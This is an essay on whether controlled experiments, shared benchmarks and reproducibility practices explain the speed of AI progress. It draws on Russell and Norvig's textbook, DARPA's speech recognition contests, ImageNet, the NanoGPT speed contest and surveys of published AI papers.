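# Do controlled experiments and benchmarks explain the speed of AI progress?

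## The claim that better research methods made AI progress faster

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to understand intelligence and to build machines that have it. John McCarthy coined the field's name for a 1956 workshop. For decades afterwards, the field went through cycles of high hopes and funding cuts. Since about 2012 it has advanced very quickly, and researchers disagree about why. Some credit faster computers and larger datasets. Others credit the way AI researchers test ideas, compare results and build on each other's methods.

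In the third edition of their leading textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote that AI progress had sped up over the previous decade, and they attributed this to "greater use of the scientific method in experimenting with and comparing approaches". They added that theoretical understanding of intelligence had improved together with working systems, and that AI's subfields had become more integrated with each other and with other disciplines.

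They used "scientific method" to mean that researchers had to test hypotheses in rigorous experiments and analyse the results statistically, and could repeat each other's work using shared repositories of data and code. They dated this change from 1987. Their main example was speech recognition, where statistical models trained on real recordings had displaced many ad hoc designs.

The sentence about speed appeared word for word in the second edition (2003), so "the past decade" first meant roughly the 1990s and, by 2010, the 2000s. Neither edition's summary gives a figure for the speed. The second edition was also inconsistent about integration. In its summary, the subfields were coming together, but in the history a few pages earlier, vision and robotics were drifting away from mainstream AI. By 2010, Russell and Norvig had placed that drift in the 1990s and written that it had reversed.

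### Neats, scruffies and the fourth edition

In a footnote to the same chapter, Russell and Norvig described the change as a victory of the "neats" over the "scruffies". Neats want AI theories to be mathematically rigorous, while scruffies would rather try many ideas, write programs and see what works. Russell and Norvig thought both approaches were important. They saw the shift toward neatness as a sign of maturity, but left open whether a new scruffy idea would disrupt it.

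Deep learning, which trains networks made of many layers of simple adjustable units, took off in speech recognition in 2011. In 2012 a deep learning system won ImageNet, a large image-recognition contest, by a wide margin. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2020) added in a footnote that deep learning "may represent a resurgence of the scruffies".

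Russell and Norvig also rewrote the summary in 2020 and removed the sentence about speed. They now write that AI has matured in theory and method, and that real systems improved because the field moved from logic to probability and from hand-written knowledge to learning from data. They therefore attribute better systems to what researchers build, whereas in 2010 they had attributed faster progress to how researchers test things. They also gave benchmarks more space in the body of the chapter, where they list about ten shared problem sets and describe them as the norm for demonstrating progress.

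The 2010 sentence therefore raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether better testing sped up AI in the 1990s and 2000s, and the second is whether it explains the much larger advances since 2012, which Russell and Norvig had not seen when they wrote the sentence. The answer could be yes to the first and no to the second.

In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) argues that modern AI has advanced through large-scale experimentation and performance on benchmarks far more than through explanatory theory. Nguyen also distinguishes confirmatory research, which tests a prediction made in advance, from exploratory research, which starts from a reproducible result and tinkers with it. Deep learning is mostly exploratory. This doesn't fit well with the textbook's account, in which hypotheses are rigorously tested, but it does fit the scruffies, who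 kept trying everything but began measuring the results on benchmarks.

### The basic terms in one example

A benchmark is a fixed combination of a task, a dataset and a scoring rule. In MNIST, for example, the task is to identify handwritten digits, the dataset is 70,000 labelled images, and the score is the share of images the program gets wrong. The program learns from a training set of 60,000 images, and researchers use the other 10,000, the test set, only to score the finished program. Researchers used MNIST for some years to test their methods, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts.

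The best existing method, the baseline, gets 3.0% of the test images wrong. The group's new system, which has a new kind of layer and a new training rule, gets 2.0% wrong. But the group also used ten times as much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP).

A controlled comparison changes only the feature under study and keeps data, computing power and tuning equal. The group therefore retrains the baseline with ten times its original compute and tunes it as carefully as the new model. The baseline's error falls to 2.3%, which shows that seven tenths of the apparent improvement came from compute. The group then runs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed. Removing the new training rule raises the error back to 2.3%, but removing the new layer leaves it at 2.0%, so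 the layer contributed nothing.

### Four explanations, each with its own mechanism

Controlled experiments would speed up progress by reducing the effort spent on things that do not work. A group that skipped the ablation above would carry its useless layer into the next system, and other groups would copy it. This explanation holds only if researchers actually run controlled comparisons, and a published table of scores does not prove that they did.

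Benchmark comparison can work even when nobody knows why a method wins, because a shared score shows everyone which method is ahead, and they can copy and modify it. The fullest modern account is the statistician David Donoho's *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), which credits AI's speed to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can rerun exactly, and public challenges with a leaderboard. When all three are in place, a researcher can start running another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, and then try a change. Donoho expects this to let many more people contribute and to reduce the energy they waste wondering whether a reported result is real.

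*Position* (2025), a critique of testing AI with human exams, summarises a related argument by the machine learning researcher Moritz Hardt. He argues that benchmarks with fixed training and test sets kept barriers to entry low and produced model rankings that often hold on other datasets. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, benchmarks began as a tool for funding decisions and became an "iron rule", under which a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing score.

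Theory would help by narrowing the search for good designs. A proof or a good mathematical model can rule out a design before anyone uses compute to test it, and a theory borrowed from another field lets researchers use that field's results. Nguyen doubts that theory does much of this for modern networks. They can have trillions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and real data are too messy to fit the assumptions that make proofs possible. Researchers can predict some regularities, such as that more compute tends to improve performance, but these predictions typically hold only in closely related settings.

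Integration would make each discovery more useful, because subfields that share techniques would not each have to make it separately. If vision, speech and translation all use the same sort of model, one better way of training it improves all three. Russell and Norvig quote the computer scientist David McAllester, who in 1998 described early AI as isolated from the rest of computer science and said this isolation was ending.

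### The rivals

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), made the best-known case for computing power in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". His reason is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, while most researchers plan as if it were constant. Russell and Norvig cite an estimate that the computing power used in top AI applications doubled every 3.4 months in the late 2010s, or grew more than tenfold a year.

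Data is a rival explanation that already appeared in the 2010 edition, a few pages before the sentence about the scientific method. Russell and Norvig described experiments by Michele Banko and Eric Brill on a language task, in which a mediocre algorithm trained on 100 million words beat the best known algorithm trained on 1 million. On that evidence, the amount of data mattered more than the choice of algorithm, which careful comparison is supposed to improve.

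Increases in money and people may also explain some of the speed. According to AI Index figures reproduced by Russell and Norvig, the number of AI papers published each year rose 20-fold between 2010 and 2019, to about 20,000. A field with twenty times the output could progress faster even if its methods had not improved.

Donoho calls the compute argument "brutal scaling" and objects that scaling yields very little improvement. Error falls with the size of models and datasets only as a power law with an exponent close to zero. With an exponent of 0.05, for example, a millionfold increase in resources cuts the error in half. But at the growth rate just quoted, a millionfold increase takes under six years, so scaling could still account for a large share of the field's progress despite being very inefficient.

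### Inputs, and ways of finding better inputs

These two lists conflict less than they seem to. A trained model's performance $P$ depends on its training compute $C$, its data $D$ and its algorithm $A$, so $P = f(C, D, A)$. Controlled experiments, benchmarks, theory and integration affect performance indirectly, by helping researchers find better inputs, chiefly better algorithms but also better data and better uses of a given amount of compute. Money and people also act indirectly, by providing the inputs and supporting the search for better ones.

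Compute and benchmarks may both have driven progress. Sutton's claim depends on both, because it is about general methods that make good use of computation, and researchers had to discover which methods those were. In the digit example, compute supplied most of the gain, and the group learned this from the controlled comparison.

Research methods and computing resources also affect each other. According to Donoho, the 2012 ImageNet result, a benchmark score, drew attention and then huge investment to deep learning, so part of the later growth in compute may trace back to a benchmark. Cheap computing, in turn, lets researchers rerun each other's experiments quickly. Donoho starts from this point, estimating that the world's computing capacity had grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones arrived. This mutual influence makes it hard to assign each factor a percentage of the credit. It is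 still sensible to ask how much slower AI would have moved, given the same growth in compute and data, if researchers had tested and compared their methods less well.

### What "faster" could mean

Any answer needs a measure of speed, and there are at least three in use.

Benchmark scores are the oldest measure of AI progress. Russell and Norvig report that the error rate in the ImageNet contest fell from 28% in 2010 to 2% in 2017. How fast that progress looks depends on how the change is measured. A fall from 28% to 14% and a fall from 4% to 2% both halve the error rate, but the first is 14 percentage points and the second is 2. The same history can therefore look like a slowdown in percentage points or steady progress in proportional terms. Scores also have a maximum, and once systems reach it, the benchmark can't measure further progress.

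Another measure is the amount of training compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. If that amount falls over time, the reduction is software progress, which comes from better algorithms or better data. The related "compute-equivalent gain" measures the same kind of saving for a single improvement. Of the three measures, the compute needed for a fixed score is the closest to what better research methods could have affected, because it excludes growth in compute. Training time is a poor substitute. Russell and Norvig cite a 100-fold drop in two years for an image-recognition task, but that drop could have come from faster chips, or more of them, as easily as from better ideas.

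The newest measure is how long a task an AI system can complete at a fixed success rate, such as 50%, with length measured by the time a skilled person would need. This measure has no ceiling at 100% and is closer to practical use. But like a raw benchmark score, it doesn't separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms.

### What would show that a method caused the speed

The easiest thing to check is timing, since a field that benchmarks speed up should accelerate after it adopts them. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, date the practice of using datasets as benchmarks to the 1980s, and find today's machine learning surprisingly similar to the pattern classification of the 1960s. Adoption in the 1980s fits an acceleration in the 1990s reasonably well, but fits the jump of 2012 badly, unless benchmarks also needed something else to have their effect, such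 as enough compute. Dates for single fields are better evidence than dates for AI as a whole, because computers got faster for every field at once while different fields adopted benchmarks at different times.

Donoho compares fields that lack one of three practices: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on common challenges. Much computational science shares data and code but has no common challenge. The Netflix Challenge, a million-dollar contest that ended in 2009, had data and a leaderboard but no widespread sharing of code. Clinical researchers often cannot share patient data. Donoho writes that progress "seems notably slower" in such fields, but gives no measured rates to support this impression. The fields also differ in other ways. For example, a clinical study may wait years for its outcomes, while a digit classifier can be scored immediately.

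The limited sharing among big AI laboratories is a harder case for Donoho, who noted in 2023 that those other than Meta often did not share data or models. If rapid progress required open exchange, it should have slowed at the leading laboratories as they became less open, but Nguyen was still explaining rapid advances in July 2026. Perhaps a large company can run its own exchange internally, with common code and leaderboards. In that case, the practices would speed up progress even when they were not open to outsiders.

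The claim needs evidence that the mechanism works, as well as evidence from timing and comparison. If controlled experiments sped up AI, most of the comparisons that researchers relied on should have been fair, and the winning methods should have kept winning under new conditions. But Nguyen cites findings that different implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently, and that the best algorithm or architecture often changes with the experimental settings.

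The claim also requires ruling out rival explanations, and counterfactual arguments can mislead here. Donoho argues that if deep learning had not won in 2012, some other technique would have improved in much the same way, given equal investment. That may be right, but because the argument holds investment constant, it shows at most that deep learning was replaceable. It does not show that sharing and challenges mattered more than money.

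An experiment can do better by also training the old algorithm with the new amount of compute and the new algorithm with the old amount. Suppose the old algorithm makes 30% errors with the old compute and 20% with the new, while the new algorithm makes 28% with the old compute and 5% with the new. The total gain is 25 points. The algorithm accounts for 2 of those points if it is changed before the compute, and 15 if it is changed after. Both figures are correct, because the new algorithm helps more when there is more compute. Wherever that happens, the gain due to algorithms can only be stated for a specified amount of compute.

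## Case histories: what happened when fields adopted shared tests

Speech recognition is the best-documented case of a field changing how it tested its methods. American research on it nearly stopped after 1969 and restarted in the mid-1980s, when the main government funder began giving competing teams a common test.

### Pierce's attacks and the ten-year gap

In 1966 John Pierce, a Bell Laboratories executive who had supervised the development of the transistor, chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on machine translation. Its report persuaded the US government to stop funding the subject. In 1969 he criticised speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. Mark Liberman, in *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of an IBM speech researcher, calls the letter's effect even more devastating than the report's. Most American companies and universities left the field or worked on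 very small problems, such as recognising single words spoken by one person from a short list.

Pierce objected mainly to speech researchers' methods. He said they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody could build on the results. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. He thought a machine that could transcribe anything would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, which implied that engineers should wait for the science.

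One funder, the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, carried on with a five-year programme that began in 1971 and had numerical goals. Systems had to handle connected speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) holds this programme up as a model of how to set a research challenge, and Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, beat the targets on schedule. But Harpy's training and test recordings came from the same five speakers, who could say only a narrow range of sentences. DARPA then stopped funding speech recognition for about ten years (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022, *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing*). So a clear target was not enough to keep the field going, even though researchers met it. A funder can learn from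 a pass mark that one system was good enough, but can't use it to track later progress.

### How an evaluation round worked

When DARPA returned to speech recognition around 1986, it had to persuade sceptics that it was not paying for what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a sociological history of AI research, reports that the programme manager Allen Sears had proposed in 1985 to solve this problem by scoring every team's system on recordings it had never processed. In this method, called shared-task evaluation or the common task framework, many teams work on one task with the same data, and a neutral party scores them all by the same rule.

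The National Bureau of Standards was the neutral party. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, by the Bureau's David Pallett (1987), set out the rules for the first round, between Carnegie Mellon and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts.

1. Texas Instruments recorded people reading sentences about managing naval resources, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.
2. The Bureau gave both teams a large part of the recordings for training. It held others back, and in the last week of February it sent each team 100 test sentences.
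3. Each team ran its recogniser on all 100 sentences with a grammar, which limits the words that can follow one another, and again without one. It could change nothing else between the two runs.
4. Three people visited both sites and read 30 sentences each into the same type of microphone. The recognisers were so slow that they got through only three to five sentences in half an hour, and processed the rest later.
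5. Each team reported its scores to DARPA's other researchers, and the Bureau analysed the results in detail.

Scoring software lined up each output with the correct transcript and counted three kinds of mistake. If a system replaces $S$ words with wrong ones, deletes $D$ words and inserts $I$ extra ones, and the transcript has $N$ words, then

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words.

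Running each system with and without a grammar was a small controlled comparison, and it showed that scores depended heavily on how far the test restricted what people could say. *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) gives typical figures for the next round, in October 1987. The best systems replaced 2.5% of words, deleted 1.5% and inserted 2.5%, for a word error rate of 6.5%. In the worst case, without a grammar, a system made about three errors for every two words spoken.

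The first round also did not fully separate testing from development. Teams could not tune their systems on the test sentences, but they could rerun the test to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm, and Pallett admitted that doing this extensively amounted to training on the test. Some of the grammars came from a list of sentences that included the test sentences. BBN, one of the two contestants, had written that list and, in a project report, counted specifying the database among its own tasks, so it had helped create the test.

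Computing power limited the tests as well as the recognisers. The planners had set aside 1,200 test sentences for each type of system but cut this to 100, partly because the systems would take so long to process them.

### What the first contests compared

In Koch and Peterson's account, Charles Wayne, who had recently come from the National Security Agency, organised a contest in 1987 between two approaches to speech recognition. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules, and BBN entered a hidden Markov model (HMM), a statistical model that treats speech as the output of a hidden sequence of sounds. The HMM won narrowly. In 1988 five more teams joined, and the HMM beat the rule-based system decisively.

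Given a recording $A$, a statistical recogniser looks for the word sequence

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W),$$

where $P(A \mid W)$ is the probability of the recorded sounds if the speaker said $W$, and $P(W)$ is the probability of anyone saying $W$ in the first place. A program estimates both from examples. More recordings and faster computers can therefore improve the recogniser without anyone writing new rules. Linguists had dismissed this as "dumb engineering", John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's system, told Koch and Peterson.

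Documents from the time don't fully support the story of the contest, starting with its dates. Liberman says Wayne started the programme in 1986, but AI Magazine (2020), in its introduction to a history of language technology by Liberman and Wayne, puts Wayne's arrival at DARPA in 1988. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the March 1987 workshop, still names Commander Sears as programme manager. The proceedings are the only one of these sources written at the time, so Sears probably ran the first round and Wayne took over later.

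The more serious problem is that BBN and Carnegie Mellon took different tests in March 1987. Pallett records that BBN tested its system on 100 sentences by four speakers whose voices it had been trained on. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on 100 other sentences, by ten speakers, using a system meant to work for anyone, a harder task than recognising familiar voices. The teams had only the live readings in common, and they could use different scoring software. Each recorded test contained only about 830 words, so if a system got 10% of them wrong, chance alone could move its score by two points either way. BBN's narrow win is therefore almost no evidence that statistical methods worked better than rule-based ones.

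The June 1988 round was much fairer. The Bureau chose the same 300 sentences for every system and distributed standard scoring software. For systems meant to work for any speaker, researchers also agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers, none of whom were in the test. If the contests settled the argument between rules and statistics, they did so in 1988. By April, Carnegie Mellon was already reporting results for its own HMM system, SPHINX.

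Accounts of the prize also differ somewhat. Koch and Peterson write that the winner got the grant and everyone had to share their methods. Cieri and colleagues describe several teams working in parallel, competing and cooperating, with each team required to explain what it had changed and how much that had helped. This requirement may have mattered more than the prize, because it led teams to run something like ablations and show the results to their rivals.

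### Error rates in the following years

A single curve of speech recognition errors from 1987 onwards would be misleading, because the task kept changing. BBN had halved its word error rate by modelling each sound differently depending on its neighbours, and results on the naval sentences were soon good enough for DARPA to want something harder. *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) describes a new large-vocabulary test drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*. Later tests used broadcasts and telephone calls.

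In 2002 the best speech recognition systems still got one word in three wrong in ordinary conversation, according to Nextgov's *Automated transcription and translation systems* (2002). This error rate was higher than the 6.5% of 1987 because the task was harder, and the 1987 systems could not have handled it at all. In 2017 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 5.1% on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, close to the rate for professional transcribers.

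Liberman wrote in 2010 that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable in many applications "without any major breakthroughs", because a very large number of small improvements had accumulated over several decades. This was just before deep learning took off in speech recognition, so his account covers almost exactly the period that Russell and Norvig had in mind when they credited the scientific method. It supports them well on one point, that teams could recognise a small improvement and keep it. But it describes gradual gains over decades, which is much slower than AI progress since 2012.

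### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet's creators paid online workers to label pictures, and so built a dataset far larger than any that academic researchers had used before. From 2010 they ran an annual contest in which entrants trained programs on about 1.2 million of the images, in 1,000 categories. Each program named five categories for each test image, and an error was counted if none of the five was correct.

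In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best rival. The winning error rate in 2010 had been 28%, so the older methods had improved by about two percentage points in two years, while AlexNet beat them by another eleven. This suggests that a shared test is not enough to produce fast progress, since the teams using older methods had the same data, scoring rule and public ranking but barely improved.

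Unlike its rivals, AlexNet used a method that could make use of far more computation. Koch and Peterson describe it as nearly identical in design to LeNet, a network from 1989, but scaled up from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games, made this scale practical because they do many simple calculations at once. Andrew Ng's group at Stanford had reported in 2009 that GPUs could train certain neural networks up to 70 times faster. AlexNet took five or six days to train on two GPUs. At a seventieth of the speed, it would have taken about a year, too long for a method that needed repeated attempts to get right.

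The size of the dataset mattered because a network with 60 million parameters can memorise a small set of images. Alspector and Dietterich list large datasets, GPUs and algorithmic innovations as the three causes of the deep learning revolution. Koch and Peterson think there was no major intellectual advance. Their view probably underrates AlexNet, which used a simpler kind of unit that trains faster and randomly switched off units during training to discourage memorising.

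The contest could not determine how much each cause contributed, because it ranked complete systems that differed in algorithm, hardware and amount of computation. To separate the causes, someone would have had to train a 1989-style network with AlexNet's chips and images, and train AlexNet on a small dataset, neither of which the rules required.

The ImageNet contest made the neural network's win hard to dismiss. Neural networks had been out of fashion for a decade, partly because rival methods had better mathematical foundations. Winning by eleven points on a respected public test changed many minds quickly. Koch and Peterson note that similar trends were under way on other image datasets and in language processing. So deep learning would probably have won without ImageNet, though perhaps some years later.

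### A contest with the hardware held fixed

The NanoGPT speed contest comes closer to isolating what a shared test can do. NanoGPT is a small public program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy for training language models. In 2024 another researcher, Keller Jordan, started the contest using a program descended from it. Entrants train a model to predict a fixed sample of web text to a set standard, roughly that of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Everyone uses the same training text and the same hardware, eight Nvidia H100 chips. The fastest time wins, and the winning code is public.

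The starting time in May 2024 was 45 minutes. By mid-January 2025, less than eight months later, the record on the same hardware was just under 3 minutes, a 15-fold improvement. Later entrants cut it further. Some of the steps were as follows.

| Change | Record before (minutes) | Record after (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned learning rate and a different way of encoding word positions | 45 | 31.4 |
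| Muon, a new rule for updating the model's parameters | 31.4 | 24.9 |
| A newer version of the PyTorch software library | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| A method that lets the model use longer passages at little extra cost | 7.2 | 5.0 |

None of these steps made training 1.5 times faster, but gains multiply, and about twenty records in a row produced the 15-fold total. This is Liberman's pattern of many small improvements, but over months instead of decades. Each entrant starts from the last record-holder's code, so a new record usually differs from the old one by a few known changes, and the contest works as a series of roughly controlled comparisons.

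Bigger or newer computers cannot explain the 15-fold gain, but computing power still contributed to it. By early 2025 a full attempt took minutes and cost a few dollars, so people could try many ideas. Some of the gain came from better engineering, such as the software upgrade in the table, as well as from better learning methods. Nobody ran the race without a leaderboard, so the gain shows how fast progress can be under a shared test, but not how much of that progress the test caused. It also doesn't show whether tricks found on such a small model help on large ones.

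### The case that shared tests caused the speed

Donoho calls the combination of shared data, shared code and open contests "frictionless reproducibility", and the NanoGPT race is a nearly pure example. DARPA's speech researchers had shared data and, from October 1987, shared scoring software, but they learned about each other's methods mostly at DARPA's twice-yearly workshops. In Donoho's view, progress is slower when a new idea takes six months to reach a rival than when it takes an afternoon. The cases fit this view, but they also fit the simpler explanation that researchers had much faster computers by the 2010s.

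Liberman describes a second mechanism, in which regular scores gave DARPA proof of gradual progress and so justified stable funding over several decades, even before there was a product that many people wanted. The contrast with the 1971 programme supports him, since that programme met its targets and its funding still ended. Like Hardt, he also thinks ready-made tasks and data made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. Cieri and colleagues likewise note that shared-task programmes attract researchers they don't fund.

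Koch and Peterson make the broadest claim. They argue that AI's most dramatic progress came after, and largely because, the field let outsiders set its goals and its scoring. Until the 1980s, in their account, leading researchers received large grants with few conditions, disagreed about what intelligence was, and had no agreed way to find out who was right. DARPA managers sometimes judged projects by how confident the speaker seemed and how the other grant-holders in the room reacted. Shared scoring ended this, because a team could no longer defend a weak system with a good talk.

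Their evidence comes from 45 interviews, archives and a count of papers. The interviewees include the officials who brought formal evaluation into the field and engineers who built early statistical systems. For the count, Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 14 leading AI conferences for keywords related to five families of methods, and estimated how quickly new papers on each family appeared between 1993 and 2018.

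This is strong evidence that benchmarks changed how researchers settled arguments, but much weaker evidence about speed. The count begins six years after the first DARPA contest, so it can't be used to compare the field before and after. It also measures what people wrote about, not how well their systems worked. Koch and Peterson themselves name larger networks and datasets as the driving force after 2012. In their history, benchmarks organised the field and showed which method worked best, but most of the later speed came from scaling. People who cite them for the view that benchmarks explain modern AI leave out the role of scaling.

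### Complaints, and the charge of narrowing

Many speech researchers disliked the tests at first. Liberman recalls colleagues saying that the constant evaluations made them feel they were back in kindergarten. A deeper objection was that counting was the wrong way to study language at all. Liberman once suggested that Ken Church, then a doctoral student at MIT, add probabilities to a grammar. Church answered with a professor's maxim, "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." He later became a leading advocate of statistical methods.

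Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, wanted papers to offer theory and psychological insight as well as test results. He also promoted graphs of accuracy against the number of training examples, which favor methods that learn from little data. Koch and Peterson write that tables with a single accuracy score have largely replaced these graphs, and they see this as a small example of a general loss.

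They argue that benchmarks helped turn AI into a "monoculture". After 2013, papers on neural networks multiplied while the number on other approaches stayed flat, so the other approaches' share of the field shrank. When a paper's importance depends on getting the best score, the safest career move is to adjust the method that currently scores best. The neglected methods had advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as decisions that people can follow and modest needs for data and electricity. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of the work, argues that benchmarks and deep learning reinforced each other, because benchmarks rewarded deep learning's accuracy and nobody could judge such opaque models in any other way.

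One reply is that shared tests did not narrow the field for their first 25 years. Decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks all had periods of popularity between 1987 and 2012. Koch and Peterson acknowledge this and attribute it partly to scarce data and computing power, which kept the methods close in accuracy, and partly to the greater weight that peer review and theory still had. Their explanation makes benchmarks at most a contributing cause of the later narrowing, because any sound test will lead researchers to a method that is much more accurate than the others.

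Benchmarks also helped two unfashionable ideas gain acceptance. Statistical speech recognition was dismissed as "dumb engineering" until it outperformed its rivals, and only a minority of researchers were interested in neural networks until 2012. Both ideas might have taken longer to catch on if the field had relied only on the opinions of its leading members.

The complaint that benchmarks ignore virtues such as efficiency is harder to answer, but it applies more to particular scoring rules than to shared tests in general. The NanoGPT race sets a target for model quality and scores the time needed to reach it, so it rewards efficiency. We can't tell from any benchmark whether an abandoned approach would have overtaken deep learning after another decade of serious work. But deep learning has not stalled since 2021, when Koch and Peterson's history ends, so if abandoning other approaches did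 any harm, it has not yet appeared as slower progress.

### Money, data and computers arrived with the tests

Too many things changed at once for the speech case to serve as a clean before-and-after experiment. DARPA's funding and its shared tests returned at the same time, and they brought data with them, since a shared test needs shared recordings. In 1992 DARPA supported the new Linguistic Data Consortium to collect and distribute language data, because even the largest companies could not easily afford enough of their own. AI Magazine's summary of Liberman and Wayne's history credits the success to quantitative targets, strong multi-year funding, the common task method, growing datasets and rapidly increasing computing power. Because Wayne ran DARPA's programme and had good reason to praise its method, the four other factors on that list carry more weight.

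The history of IBM's speech group makes the inference even harder to draw. Frederick Jelinek joined IBM in 1972 and led its statistical work on general dictation while most others had given up. James Baker and Raj Reddy were also building an HMM recogniser at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. In 1986, before the first contest, BBN demonstrated the system it would enter. DARPA's tests therefore spread the winning idea but did not produce it.

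Jelinek's group at IBM also used this method, but privately, comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data with an automatic score. Liberman traces DARPA's version back to IBM. The IBM case therefore suggests that measured comparison was useful but that public contests were not necessary.

Good test results did not always change what researchers did. In 1988 DARPA began funding an eight-year programme on neural networks, and according to Alspector and Dietterich its evaluations showed "clear superiority" in speech recognition, target recognition and sonar. Yet in the 1990s researchers gradually moved from neural networks to methods with better theory. Training networks with many layers needed more computation than anyone then had. When better computers and larger datasets arrived, a similar result on ImageNet transformed the field within about a year.

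These cases are also a biased sample. Historians write about ImageNet because it mattered, and few people write about a benchmark that nobody used or one that sent a field in a useless direction for five years. Pallett's notes record one small failure. For October 1987, the Bureau reused 40 sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March so that teams could show their progress, but nobody completed the analysis. Estimating how much a shared test usually speeds up a field would require a list of all the tests that funders and researchers started, including the unsuccessful ones.

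## Surveys and re-runs of published work: how controlled were the comparisons?

DARPA's speech contests covered only a small part of AI, but Russell and Norvig made their claim about the whole field and dated the change in its methods from 1987. If they were right, AI papers from the 1990s onwards should contain tested hypotheses and fair comparisons. Researchers have checked this by counting what papers contain and by re-running published experiments.

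### What AI papers contained in 1990

*A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) covered 150 of the 160 papers from the 1990 conference, known as AAAI-90. One person read them all and answered the same questions about each. Some questions were about the paper's purpose, such as whether it defined a formal model, presented an algorithm or described a working system, and others were about how its authors tried to convince readers that they had succeeded.

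| What the paper contained | Papers (of 150) |
|---|---|
| At least one example | 133 |
| Repeated trials, beyond a single example | 63 |
| A hypothesis or prediction | 25 |
| A comparison of performance between techniques | 24 |
| A follow-up experiment to probe a result | 18 |
| A negative result | 4 |

The claim that a program works did not count as a hypothesis. Only about one paper in six compared two techniques, which is the minimum for a controlled comparison.

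Cohen found two research styles and linked them to the neats and the scruffies. In 104 "model-centered" papers, researchers defined formal models, proved theorems and designed algorithms, mostly for toy problems such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. In 37 "system-centered" papers, researchers built large programs for more realistic tasks. Only eight papers combined the two styles.

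The model builders rarely found out whether their results mattered in practice. For example, they often calculated how slow an algorithm would be in the worst case, but not how often that case would come up. The system builders had realistic tasks, but they usually had no account of how their programs ought to behave, so they had no hypothesis to test. Cohen pointed out that building a program that does something does not test a hypothesis, because nobody had claimed that such a program was impossible.

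Nobody checked whether a second reader would classify the papers the same way, but the counts are low enough that some mistakes would not change the overall result. Three years after the date Russell and Norvig gave, most papers at a leading conference did not contain the kind of experiment they had in mind. If the whole field adopted such experiments, it mostly did so later.

### Could anyone repeat the experiments?

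Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, looked at 400 papers published between 2013 and 2016 at two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They checked each of the 325 papers that reported experiments for 16 items that would help another team repeat the work, including data, code, settings and the hypothesis. On average, the papers had about a quarter of the items, and none had all of them. Gundersen later complained in *AI Magazine* that researchers did not state their hypotheses or predictions explicitly.

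For several items, Gundersen and Kjensmo gave credit only if the paper named the item explicitly, as in "to address this problem", so a paper with an obvious aim could still lose the point. Because they did not try to repeat any of the experiments, their survey shows that documentation was poor, but not how many results were wrong.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to read 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of experimental papers that provided code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. Four of the conferences introduced checklists to encourage this, but the share was already rising and did not measurably rise faster afterwards.

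They also estimate that the share of repeatable papers rose from 28% to 64%, but this estimate is much less certain because it rests on only 22 earlier attempts to repeat a paper. Those attempts succeeded for 6 of 7 papers with both code and data and for 5 of 15 with data alone. The first group has only seven papers, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%.

The rise in sharing came too late to fit well with Donoho's argument that shared code and data made AI fast. In 2014, two years after AlexNet, deep learning had taken off but only 13% of experimental papers shared code, though a few important groups may have shared theirs. Coakley and colleagues could not track hypotheses and predictions because too few papers in their hand-checked sample stated any.

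Shared code does not always reproduce the published number. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), AI agents tried to re-run experiments from papers that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, had selected for special presentation. Of 167 planned checks, 132 ran, but only 19 gave the reported number. This count probably understates how many results can be reproduced, since agents make mistakes and different hardware can change a result slightly.

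To find out how many gains were real, researchers have to correct any unfair comparisons and run the experiments again. Repeating an experiment exactly isn't enough, because a badly tuned baseline will produce the same misleading result.

### How tuning can create a gain

Before training a network, researchers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's parameters. They tune these settings by trying several values and keeping the best. Tuning takes time and compute, and researchers naturally put more of both into their own method than into the one they hope to beat.

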